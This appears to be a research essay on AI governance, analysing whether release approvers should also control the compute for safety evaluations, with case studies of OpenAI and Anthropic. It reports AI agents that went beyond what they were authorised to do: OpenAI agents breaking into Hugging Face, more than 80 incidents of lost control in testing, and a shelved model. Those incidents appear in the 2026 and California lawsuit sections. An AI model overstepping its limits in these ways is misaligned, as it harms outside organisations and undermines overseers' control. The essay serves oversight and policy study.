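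### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI separates advice from decisions more formally. Before deployment, each model covered by its framework goes through automated tests, called "scalable evaluations", and the results go into a Capabilities Report. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes as a cross-functional team of internal safety leaders. The SAG can find that the model has crossed a danger threshold and recommend safeguards, find that it has not, or recommend a "deep dive", slower research that may involve human experts. It can also ask for more evaluation when it reviews the safeguards for a release.

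OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) sends its recommendations to "OpenAI Leadership", defined as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, that person makes the final decision on release and accepts any remaining risk, and is also responsible for "resourcing the implementation" of the framework.

OpenAI's only example of resourcing is additional work on safeguards, so including evaluation compute requires a small inference. The inference seems safe because the framework cannot operate without tests. If so, OpenAI combines release approval and compute allocation more clearly than Anthropic, which splits approval between two people and whose clause on resources is open to interpretation. One advantage of OpenAI's clearer arrangement is that if the tests prove inadequate, the chief executive cannot blame another department for failing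 to resource them. That advantage would shrink if the chief executive delegated the decision, and the framework sets no conditions on who could receive it, so it could go to the executive in charge of the launch.

The SAG can ask for more evidence but cannot supply the compute to produce it. OpenAI Leadership, which the SAG advises, also appoints its members and chair. Members serve one-year terms, which leadership may renew. OpenAI says this is to balance continuity with fresh perspectives, which is a sensible reason, but a member who wants another term has some reason to avoid being seen as obstructive.

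The group also cannot delay a launch by taking its time. Under the framework, the SAG has no ability to "filibuster", and leadership can decide without it. When recommending action on safeguards, the group is also supposed to be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk of severe harm. Asking for two more weeks on 2,000 processors just before a launch would be quite disruptive, so members might decide not to ask, without anyone having to refuse them.

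The SAG does have the final say on one question, whether an ambiguous case falls under the framework. OpenAI also promises to document the reports the group receives, its decisions and its reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and recommendation. A refused request for deeper testing could therefore be recorded, unlike the refusal in the invented case. But the records start late in the process. If a manager halved the number of attempts while the team was still planning its tests, the SAG would see a report on the remaining half and might not know that more had been planned.

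The board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation sits above the chief executive and can reverse a decision or order a different course. Its Safety and Security Committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, can review decisions and demand information. The foundation describes the committee's remit as safety and security practices across all of OpenAI, including the for-profit OpenAI Group PBC. However, the foundation's board is not separate from the business. After OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, nearly all of its directors, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, also sat on the for-profit company's board. Kolter was an exception, and Paul Christiano, whom the foundation has since appointed to its board and the committee, is to attend the company's board only as a non-voting observer.

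### How well OpenAI's rules describe its practice

When OpenAI published its 2025 framework, it had no model at its "Critical" level, which covers abilities that could open unprecedented routes to severe harm, and it expected to update the framework before any model got there. In August 2026, Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reported that the company was looking to update it. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and linked to the announcement of the 2025 version as the framework that applied. OpenAI had added many new controls by then, but its published division of powers over its most dangerous model was still the one it had written for weaker models.

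OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, has a chapter on responsibility for risk management. It makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for compliance in the United States and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible in the EU. It refers readers to the 2025 framework for details of how the company decides on deployments, and does not identify who allocates evaluation compute.

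OpenAI has committed to treating a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, and to applying safety margins when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. An approver who followed that practice in the invented case would not have taken ten failed attempts as evidence that the model was unable to break in. The commitment therefore reduces the incentive to test too little, since limited testing should lead to stricter treatment. The size of this effect depends on the safety margin, which the approver has considerable freedom to judge.

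OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides the company's controls into three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. The research stage focuses on containing models in isolated environments, and the stage before internal use focuses on testing alignment and monitoring behaviour. Spreading the work across stages probably makes the final approval safer, but it also spreads out decisions about staff and compute. By the time anyone considers a public release, earlier allocations will have determined much of what the company knows about the model.

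It is less clear who now does the testing. According to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups. The entry is an AI-generated summary, so it is weak evidence for the details. If it is right, access to evaluation compute may depend on who manages the testers now. Testers inside a research group may have to request processors from a manager who also wants them for training, whereas a separate team at least has its own head to argue for it.

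### Where the two powers meet

The companies differ most clearly in who could stop a release that the chief executive wants. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer probably could, by withholding approval. Nobody below the chief executive could under OpenAI's framework, so the board would have to step in.

Developers differ less in who allocates processors. Whoever divides them day to day answers to the chief executive, directly or indirectly, so the chief executive has authority over both compute and releases, even if different people handle them lower down. This is an inference from how companies work, not a finding about how any particular chief executive behaves. It should hold at any developer with a single chief executive, whatever its safety policy. Someone lower down can also hold both powers, for instance a head of research who runs both the training of new models and the team that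 tests them.

Separating release approval from compute allocation at every level would require an approver who does not answer to the chief executive. Anthropic comes closest when its case depends on marginal risk and both the board and the trust must approve. Even then, the directors would be judging a report based on tests whose budget someone under the chief executive had already set.

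## How can holding both powers distort a release decision?

A person who allocates compute for tests and later judges the results can influence the evidence before anyone reads it. They can give a test too little compute, stop it once the results look good, approve only tests the model will probably pass, or grant compute too late to matter. They can also make requesting compute so difficult that testers stop asking. Much of this can happen without a plan, through motivated reasoning: people commonly check unwelcome evidence more strictly than welcome evidence, often without noticing.

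### Too few runs, or runs that stop at a good moment

The executive in the invented case may have refused the compute for fear of what a hundred attempts would find, or may have sincerely thought that ten were enough. Someone who wants a launch will tend to find ten failed break-ins convincing. If the model had broken in on the tenth attempt, the same person might well have asked for more attempts to rule out a fluke.

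An allocator can also grant compute in instalments and stop when the results look good. Suppose a policy treats a model as dangerous if it succeeds in at least 25% of its hacking attempts, and the model's true success rate is 30%. In a fixed test of 40 attempts, the model would score below 25% by chance about 20% of the time. If the allocator instead checks the results after 20 attempts, ends the test if the model is below 25%, and otherwise grants compute for 20 more, the model's chance of passing rises to about 31%, even though the report includes every attempt.

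Good testing practice can produce this bias by accident. When a model does something alarming, testers should check whether a tool broke or a task was faulty. They should check reassuring results in the same way, since a broken tool can also make a capable model fail, but a team with a launch date has less incentive to do so.

*Too much information?* (2008), a news item about research on this kind of influence, gives an example from medicine. Even if a drug company must publish every study it runs on a new drug, it can skip the follow-up trials and start selling the drug if preliminary trials show no short-term side effects. The company hides no results, because it never runs the trials that might have produced results worth hiding.

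### Paying for the tests a model is likely to pass

How compute is divided between tests can matter as much as the total. AISI's comparison showed that extra tokens barely raise scores on medical questions. An allocator could therefore multiply the compute for a medical test, where it is least likely to reveal anything, leave the hacking test at its usual limit, and truthfully announce a large increase in evaluation compute.

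This route depends most on intent, because steering compute away from a bad result requires some idea of where the bad result is. But ordinary budgeting can have the same effect. The tests that earlier models passed already have working tools, known compute requirements and past scores for comparison. An allocator can easily cut the test that could reveal the most, one for a new danger, simply because it needs a lot of compute, is unproven and is often late.

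*Persuasion Bias in Science* describes an experiment on a similar choice. Participants playing researchers could use private information to select a sample that would help them win an evaluator's approval. They selected samples largely as theory predicted and always benefited from being able to do so, but the evaluators departed significantly from the theory.

### Late compute, and requests that nobody makes

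If the hypothetical team had received its 2,000 processors on 26 February, two days before the decision, the company's accounts would have shown a generous grant, but the team would have had time for only about a seventh of its planned work. A developer can still use results that arrive after a launch to restrict or withdraw a model. But by then customers depend on it, so evidence that would have justified a short delay may not seem strong enough to justify a withdrawal. If the developer has published the model's weights, the files needed to run it, it can no longer withdraw the model.

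Delays like this usually don't require anyone to intend them. Each postponement can be reasonable by itself, such as when a training run overruns or a customer's order comes first. But an allocator who wanted to weaken a test could give the same reasons, and an outsider would struggle to tell the difference.

Testers may also stop asking for more compute. If a request takes a day to justify and they expect nine in ten to be refused, each successful request takes about ten days of paperwork, most of a two-week testing window. They may sensibly give up and run whatever tests fit the compute they have. The allocator then sees no unmet requests and may honestly believe the testers have all they need.

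An approver can influence testing through fear as well as through paperwork. *The Politics of Investigations and Regulatory Enforcement by Independent Agents and Cabinet Appointees* (Shotts and Wiseman, 2011) models a political executive who can influence an investigator only by threatening to replace them. Enforcing a law requires investigating first, so whoever influences the investigator also influences enforcement. A head of testing whose job depends on the approver is in a similar position, even if the approver never states or intends a threat.

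### What control over evidence is worth

Most approvers have to justify releasing a model to someone else, such as a board, a second approver or the readers of a published report. Economists have studied how much influence a person in that position can gain without lying, though they had drug makers, courts and committees in mind, not AI developers.

In *Influence through ignorance* (2007), Brocas and Carrillo study a leader who decides how much evidence to gather and a decision-maker who acts on it. An earlier version, *A Theory of Influence* (2005), sets out the mathematics. The leader and the decision-maker start with the same beliefs, the leader gives up nothing to gather evidence, and both see each piece as it arrives. The decision-maker wants the action that fits the facts, while the leader prefers one particular action whatever the facts are. The leader can influence the decision only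 by choosing when to stop gathering evidence.

Suppose a board thinks a model is as likely to be safe as unsafe, and will release it once it is two-thirds sure the model is safe. The leader stops testing as soon as the board reaches two-thirds, and otherwise continues until everyone is almost certain the model is unsafe. The board then releases 75% of such models, though only 50% are safe, because it releases every safe model and half of the unsafe ones. This assumes that the leader has little use for a third option, a compromise such as a limited release.

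The board may be unable to prevent this even if it understands it. A leader who withholds a result probably has bad news, so a careful board can treat silence as a warning. But Brocas and Carrillo point out that the board can infer nothing about the facts from a leader's decision to stop gathering evidence, because the leader knows no more than the board does.

The board does better if it can investigate for itself. In a symmetric version of the same example, suppose it can learn the truth by giving up a quarter of the value it places on the compromise. The leader now has to continue until the board is five-sixths sure, or the board will investigate. The share of unsafe models the board releases falls from a half to a fifth, and it never has to investigate. Competing sources of evidence also help. According to USC, the economists' university, they reduce the leader's influence and sometimes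 eliminate it.

Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) gives the persuader more freedom. A prosecutor chooses the whole investigation, including which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but must report the outcome honestly to a judge who knows what the prosecutor chose. Suppose 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. With a perfect investigation, the judge would convict 30% of defendants. To maximize convictions, the prosecutor designs an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones, so the judge convicts 60%.

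Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, proved that when the costs of research and delay approach zero in a simple choice between approval and rejection, the power to stop an investigation becomes as valuable as the power to design all of it. An allocator who can only cut off the compute may therefore have almost as much influence as one who writes the test plan.

### A board that cannot see the budget

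In these models the decision-maker sees how much evidence there is, but a board that reads only a summary may not. In the earlier detection example, there is a 20% chance of a hazard and a 5% chance that any one run reveals it. If the board accepts a remaining risk of at most 5% and sees the number of runs, the approver needs 31 clean runs, which leave a risk of 4.9%.

Suppose the board sees only "nothing found" and assumes that the team did its usual 60 runs. The approver can stop the testing after ten, and the board would then believe the risk is 1.1% when it is really 13%. The table applies the same figures to 1,000 models, of which 200 are hazardous.

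| What the board sees | Runs | Risk the board believes | Actual risk | Hazardous models released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The number of runs | 31 | 4.9% | 4.9% | 41 |
| "Nothing found" | 60, as it assumes | 1.1% | 1.1% | 9 |
| "Nothing found" | 10 | 1.1% | 13% | 120 |

The approver could even have stopped after one run, since the report would have read the same. An approver who realises that the board is counting on 60 runs and says nothing is misleading it, but one who has never thought about what the board assumes may cause the same 120 releases in good faith.

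Showing the board the number of runs removes most of the approver's advantage, but not all of it. A perfect test would allow the release of 80% of these models. With 31 visible runs, the board releases 84%, almost exactly the maximum an approver could achieve using Kamenica and Gentzkow's method. With ten hidden runs, it releases 92%. An approver who wants the launch will still stop at 31 runs rather than continue to 60. If 5% is the risk at which the board is indifferent between releasing and shelving a model, the board gains almost nothing from evidence that only just meets its standard.

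### A board that suspects

A board should refuse release once it thinks the chance that the team did ten runs instead of 60 is above roughly 30%. If it thinks the chance is even, "nothing found" leaves a risk of about 7.5%. But the board would then turn down every model with that report, including those that really had 60 clean runs and the 800 in every thousand that are harmless.

A careful approver therefore has a reason to prove how much testing took place. If approvers can show a reliable count, those with 31 runs or more will show it, and the board can assume that the rest did fewer. Approvers then have to meet the 31-run standard again to avoid suspicion, even if no one orders them to.

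The count has to include failed runs. A hazardous model passes 95% of its runs in this example, so an approver who could discard failures would need only about 33 runs to collect 31 passes. *Strategic Disclosure of Research Results* analyses a biased researcher who can report selectively like this. When nobody else can observe how much research was done, the researcher has to do more of it to be believed, and ends up worse off. Henry and Ottaviani likewise note that their results would hold for privately gathered evidence only if the evaluator could see how long the research had lasted.

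Real boards may not be sceptical enough. In an experiment reported in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026), a sender saw up to 50 pieces of evidence and could show a receiver at most one or three. Receivers knew how many pieces the sender had and were rightly more sceptical when the number was higher, but their guesses were still too favourable. A company board may not know the number, which would make it harder to judge how sceptical to be. The experiment also gives some reason for optimism about approvers, since a minority of senders consistently declined to show good-looking evidence when they knew the truth was bad.

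Making test results visible can also discourage testing. *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Herresthal, 2022) models a company that can test a product free of charge until a deadline, and a regulator with a stricter safety standard. Both want to withdraw the product if it is certainly unsafe. When the regulator sees every test, the company may stop early, because mildly bad results could lead the regulator to withdraw a product the company would rather keep. When testing is private, the company keeps testing and withdraws the product if it finds a serious problem. If the two standards are far enough apart, both sides do better with private testing.

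This problem arises only when the regulator starts out willing to keep the product. If the regulator would otherwise withdraw it, the company has nothing to lose by testing, so it keeps testing. For AI developers, this suggests that visible budgets are safest before a release, provided the board refuses by default. Visible budgets might discourage further testing of a model that is already in use.

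### The case for keeping the powers together

The ideal decision-maker in Henry and Ottaviani's paper holds both powers. The decision-maker, a statistician taken from Abraham Wald's 1945 work, pays for each piece of evidence and decides whether to approve. The statistician keeps gathering evidence while the case is doubtful, and stops once the evidence is good enough to approve or bad enough to reject. This works because the same person knows how doubtful the case is and how bad a mistake would be.

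An approver may know that more runs of one test would add little, and that the same compute could settle a different question, such as how the model behaves when a customer gives it access to a company network. An allocator in another department would know less about both points. If that department divided its processors evenly between tests, it would use many of them on questions that could no longer affect the decision.

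One person with both powers is also easier to hold responsible. If the powers are separate and a dangerous model is released, the approver can say the evidence was weak because the allocator refused more compute, and the allocator can reply that the approver accepted it anyway. A person with both powers has neither excuse. That person can also delay a launch to get better evidence without having to persuade another department.

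The manager of a separate testing budget may use every processor to avoid a budget cut next year, and may gain staff and status by finding that more tests are necessary. Under the Institute of Medicine's definition, these are secondary interests, just as a launch bonus is. Unnecessary tests do harm if they take compute from monitoring or hold back a useful and harmless model.

Henry and Ottaviani formalize this worry. In their main model, an informer, such as a drug company, pays for research and gains from approval whether or not the product is good. An evaluator gains if a good product is approved and loses if a bad one is. Because the evaluator pays nothing for research, it demands more of it than would be best for the two of them together, which leads the informer to give up on good products too early.

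They compare three arrangements: the informer has one chance to ask for approval, the evaluator can keep asking for more evidence, or the evaluator commits to a standard in advance. If research is free and delay does no harm, committing in advance produces no mistakes, while giving the informer one chance lets through too many bad products. Once research is expensive enough, giving the informer one chance yields a higher combined payoff than committing in advance. If delay does enough harm, one chance yields the higher payoff however cheap the research is.

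The result supports giving more power to the side that pays for testing, but it does not support a dual role, because the evaluator can refuse even with a single request. An informer who could also approve would prefer to approve immediately, without any research. The combined payoff also covers only the two parties, so it leaves out harm to anyone else, such as a company whose network someone breaks into with a released model's help.

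Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, doubt that one person can properly investigate both sides of a question. In their model, nobody can observe how hard an investigator works, and pay can depend only on the final decision. An investigator who has found evidence for one side has little reason to look for evidence on the other, because it could cancel out the first finding and forfeit the reward. Two advocates, each paid only if their own side wins, have no such reason to hold back. *Partisan Advocates* extends this work and concludes that partisans also cost less to hire than impartial experts.

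On this view, a testing team that fights for its budget may be doing what a good process needs, because somebody should be trying hard to find reasons against release. But the argument holds only if a third person weighs the cases for and against release. When the launch's main advocate also makes the decision and controls the testing team's budget, the two sides can't compete fairly.

### When each side is right

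The case for giving one person both powers depends mainly on how much of the harm from a launch that person would bear. Suppose a launch brings 1 unit of benefit if the model is harmless and does 19 units of harm if it is hazardous, so it breaks even when the risk of hazard is 5%. The other figures come from the detection example. The table shows what a person with both powers would choose if they received the full benefit of the launch but bore either all of the harm or a tenth of it.

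| Share of the harm borne | Each run costs 0.5% of the launch's value | Each run costs 2% |
|---|---|---|
| All | Release after 76 clean runs | Shelve the model untested |
| A tenth | Release after 30 clean runs | Release the model untested |

An approver who bears all the harm from a release needs no supervision in this decision. They test well past the board's standard when testing takes little compute, and cancel the launch when adequate testing would take too much. An approver who bears only a tenth of the harm skips testing that takes a lot of compute and launches anyway. Scarce compute is therefore a convincing defence only from someone who would also have been willing to cancel the launch.

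An executive at an AI developer probably bears some of the harm from a bad release, through legal liability, a damaged reputation and a guilty conscience. But if the worst outcome is a serious attack on other people's computer systems, most of the loss would still fall on outsiders, which favours separating the two powers for severe risks. When a fault mainly annoys paying customers, such as clumsy formatting, the company bears most of the loss itself, and keeping the powers together is probably more efficient.

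Hacking tests cost little compared with a major launch, so money is a weak argument for leaving the launch's sponsor in control. Delay is a stronger argument, especially if the model would help people defend their systems or if two more weeks of testing would probably change nothing. Holding both powers is also less risky when the board can see every test run and the developer can still withdraw the model. In the hypothetical case, the board would have needed to know that the team had asked for a hundred attempts and got ten.

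## What do known cases inside AI companies show?

The best-documented dispute over compute inside an AI company concerned long-term research, not release testing. In July 2023, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI promised the work 20% of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023). Ten months later, both leaders had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team.

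### The Superalignment pledge

A pledge like this limits an allocator's discretion only if people can tell what it requires. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), one person familiar with the team said the team never learned how the company would count the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first and most of the total in the fourth year.

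These readings imply very different amounts of compute. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100,000 processors by July 2023. Under the first reading, the work would get 20,000 processors at any time, and under the second, 5,000. Neither number would grow as the company bought more, because the pledge covered only compute secured by that date. If the company later had 400,000 processors, 5,000 would be 1.25% of them. Under the third reading, OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing before disbanding it and still claimed to be on schedule.

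Kahn's half-dozen sources agreed that the team never received close to 20%. They said its compute came from OpenAI's ordinary budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Between budgets, researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute, but leaders routinely rejected the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, helped make the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. The team published some research, but one source said the compute shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

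All of these sources were anonymous, and they were not neutral because they had lost a dispute over the budget. Leike supported part of their account under his own name. After resigning, he wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes been "struggling for compute". This is a milder claim than that leaders routinely refused it. He also wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about the company's core priorities, according to Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*.

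Five of the sources said the team's compute shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with the board to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. But another said the team had been short of compute from the start. Sutskever never came back to work, and the sources said he had been the only member with enough political capital to argue for the team's share. If they were right, the team's compute depended partly on one person's standing with the leadership. The head of a testing team in that position might hesitate to oppose a launch.

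McGrew and Murati allocated the compute in this case, but Kahn does not describe either of them approving a release, so the dual role has to be inferred from Altman's position above them. Superalignment's research was about future systems, so no pending release depended on it, and the leaders may have thought other projects would make better use of the processors. After Leike left, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, set out an approach to safety that, in Kahn's account, gave much more weight to testing models under development than to theoretical work on later ones. Some of the compute that Superalignment wanted could have gone to testers, though that is speculation.

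OpenAI later described the pledge more broadly. In 2024, five US senators asked what steps the company was taking to honour it or, if it did not plan to, what percentage of its compute went to AI safety research. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, answered that OpenAI would keep its promise to devote 20% of its compute to safety-related research over multiple years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). His letter said the commitment had always covered safety work across the company, not one team. Altman wrote much the same in a social media post that NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers* (2024) reproduced.

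The 2023 announcement partly supports them. OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but said it expected many teams to contribute. However, it dedicated the compute to "superintelligence alignment" and described that work as an addition to existing efforts to make current models safer. The "safety efforts" in the later version would include those existing efforts, and probably release testing too. An allocator could therefore meet much of the later version by relabelling compute that other teams already used, without giving testers any more.

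### Reports of shortened testing

The Washington Post reported on 12 July 2024 that, according to staff, OpenAI had squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o, which it launched that May, into about a week. One person said that colleagues had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to release. A member of the team that tested for catastrophic risks said the team had completed its tests, but acknowledged that this had not been the best way to do them. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, though it recognised that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

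This is among the public accounts closest to the invented case, because a launch date apparently determined how long the testers had. Whoever set the date controlled one of the testers' scarce resources, but the account concerns time rather than a refusal of compute. The same leaders also appear to have given the final approval, though this is inferred from OpenAI's formal rules.

Journalists, campaigners and politicians soon repeated the claim. The Decoder (2024) wrote that GPT-4o was "reportedly rushed through safety testing". The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, cited staff claims that OpenAI had "haphazardly rushed" the tests. Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) referred to the Post's article in a letter to Altman. None of these sources appears to include a new witness, so they add little evidence to the original report.

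The Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (April 2025) that OpenAI had begun giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, down from months. Some testers had less than a week with o3, which the company was about to release. A person who had tested the earlier GPT-4 said that testers had found some of its dangerous abilities only two months into testing. OpenAI said that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it, and that it was confident in its methods.

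OpenAI's answer could be right, because a team that runs nine attempts at once for a week can make as many attempts as a team that runs one at a time for nine weeks. But extra processors do little to speed up the reading and repairs that people do between attempts, and the abilities that took two months to find in GPT-4 may have needed this slower kind of search. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI gave up any evidence by testing faster, or how much, without a count of the runs in each period.

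Unlike either newspaper, one private lawsuit attributes a decision to cut testing to a particular executive. Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025) concerns Allan Brooks, a ChatGPT user who says the product drew him into a mental health crisis. It alleges that his injuries were the foreseeable result of an "intentional decision to curtail safety testing" by OpenAI and Altman, and of a rush to release ChatGPT.

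If Brooks proved this, he would show that an approver limited testing for the sake of a launch, which is most of the conflict of interest. He would not necessarily show that compute was restricted, since a company can also curtail testing by cutting time, staff or whole categories of test. A complaint sets out what a plaintiff hopes to prove, and intent is often the hardest part. Witnesses can describe a rushed week, but proving that Altman rushed the testing in order to launch would probably take internal messages or minutes.

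### Training and releases that companies held back in 2026

In several 2026 decisions, however, leaders who controlled both compute and releases chose to hold work back. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks. This training, which rewards a model for success at practice tasks, was meant to prepare its latest models for deployment. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. After another incident on 20 September, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported that month.

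OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

Anthropic paused some work as well. It had disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during evaluations. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, it said it had halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. It also moved about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

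The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence against the claim that anyone who both approves releases and allocates evaluation compute will give the tests too little and launch anyway. Somebody at OpenAI gave the testers enough compute to find the problem, and the company's leaders acted on an unwelcome result. But outsiders tend to hear about such a decision only when the tests have worked. If an allocator had cut the tests short and the model had passed, OpenAI would have released it, with no shelving to report. The case shows that internal tests could stop a release in September 2026, but not how often they did or how many models passed because the tests were too small.

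The companies were also under close scrutiny. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported that Attorney General Rob Bonta had announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack and served OpenAI with a subpoena in September. Investigations and lawsuits make a company bear more of the harm it does to others, so leaders who cared only about their company's liability would also have become more careful in those months. A launch cancelled when nobody outside was watching would be more telling, but such a decision would seldom become public.

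The pauses also illustrate an advantage of keeping the powers together. A company can stop a large training run and reassign 150 engineers quickly if the people who see the danger also control the resources. The companies' announcements do not make clear who made these decisions, because they are generally written on behalf of the whole company. Each chief executive probably made or accepted them, given the authority that both companies' rules give to that office.

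Anthropic's transfer of engineers to security, reliability and privacy work is weaker evidence about evaluation, because that work is different from testing a model for dangerous abilities, and better reliability also pleases paying customers. The transfer shows that the company could redirect staff on a large scale, but not that its evaluators gained staff.

OpenAI and Anthropic both cut back on some testing as they became more cautious. OpenAI's September pause covered evaluation as well as training, and Anthropic stopped outsiders from running hacking tests. This is sensible when the tests themselves have done damage, so refusing to run a test is not suspicious by itself. But a company that suspends tests and releases the model anyway gives up evidence it might have needed, while holding the model back would only delay the release.

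### California's complaint against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company knowingly developed advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims, one under the state's Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance. The state is seeking court orders to change OpenAI's conduct, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each proven violation. No court had ruled on the claims when the IBTimes UK report appeared.

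The attorney general's account of motive fits the conflict of interest well. The complaint blames the Hugging Face attack on an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". It alleges that OpenAI broke its own policies and continued tests and experiments despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. On resources, it alleges "alarming gaps" in the company's safety infrastructure and monitoring, and says OpenAI learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later.

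California accuses OpenAI of continuing tests that it should have stopped or supervised better, whereas the executive in the invented case allowed too little testing. In its complaint, California also objects that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards while training and experimenting with models. Testers sometimes need a model in that state, so a court order restricting the practice could make some dangers harder to measure. The order could also require more secure environments and closer monitoring, both of which use resources that testers need.

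The complaint's introduction attributes these choices to "OpenAI", a label that covers both the OpenAI Foundation, which oversees the business, and the for-profit OpenAI Group PBC, which runs it. Which of the two made a given choice, and which person within it, matters a good deal when assessing a conflict of interest. The complaint also lists a hundred unnamed defendants, whom the state can identify later.

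OpenAI disputes the state's account of its conduct. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. In a statement quoted in the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he said OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem, including stronger safeguards and detailed technical and independent reports. OpenAI had earlier called the attack a "warning shot" and promised to invest significantly more in stopping misbehaviour quickly.

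The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has disclosed. According to the complaint, the company answered the attorney general's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen outside communications. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Detrow and Myrow, 2026) reports that Pusateri denied stonewalling and said OpenAI had briefed the attorney general's office several times and had found no other incident as severe.

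According to California's complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Bonta calling the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK points out that these were cases OpenAI itself reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The number may partly reflect how closely OpenAI monitored its agents, since a company that monitored them less closely would have had fewer cases to report.

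The lawsuit may produce better evidence than the complaint contains. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Detrow and Myrow that discovery, when each side can demand documents from the other, could produce a fuller account of what happened. That depends on the case not being settled first. Another 15 states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the Hugging Face attack. Those records may contain little about the compute used for any particular release, because the attack happened during research testing.

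### What records would show it

None of these cases documents an approver withholding evaluation compute to obtain a release. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because outsiders would need a witness or a document to find out, and potential witnesses at OpenAI had reasons to keep quiet. Kahn's sources feared losing their jobs or their vested equity, which the company's exit agreements allowed it to take back from former staff who criticised it. Altman said that OpenAI had never done so and was changing the agreements, and Kwon told the senators that the company would not enforce its non-disparagement terms.

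To prove such a case, an investigator would need the test plan from before anyone allocated compute, since later versions might contain only the tests that were given compute. The compute request and the reply would show who refused it, when, and what reason they gave. The signed release decision would show whether the same person, or someone above or below them, approved the model, and what they had read about the missing tests. Kahn's account of quarterly budgets and flex requests suggests that OpenAI has kept at least some such records, though he was describing research compute.

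Those documents would show that an approver had limited the testing, but not that the approver did it to get the model released. To establish that motive, an investigator would want messages about the launch date or about what the tests might find. The investigator would also want to know how the approver handled other compute requests that month. Turning down only the testers would be stronger evidence of the motive than turning down everyone during a real shortage.

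Processor activity logs could provide a direct test of the stated reason. The executive in the invented case wanted the processors for launch day, but the team had asked for them for the two weeks before it. The executive's explanation would be believable if the logs showed the processors being used for launch preparations throughout those two weeks, but not if they were idle until the launch.

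## What happened in other fields that joined or separated these powers?

AI companies have published little about how control of the testing budget affects their decisions, but other fields have better records. NASA let its space shuttle managers control much of the money for checking the shuttle's safety. US patent examiners and drug reviewers have worked under time limits that researchers could compare with their decisions. In the Indian state of Gujarat, economists and a regulator changed who picks and pays the people who measure factory pollution. Only the NASA case fully combines the power to approve with control over resources for checking, but the other three offer far more decisions to compare.

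### Columbia and the managers who paid for safety checks

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its seven astronauts. During the launch about two weeks earlier, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and hit the wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded in its *Report Volume I* (2003) that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam.

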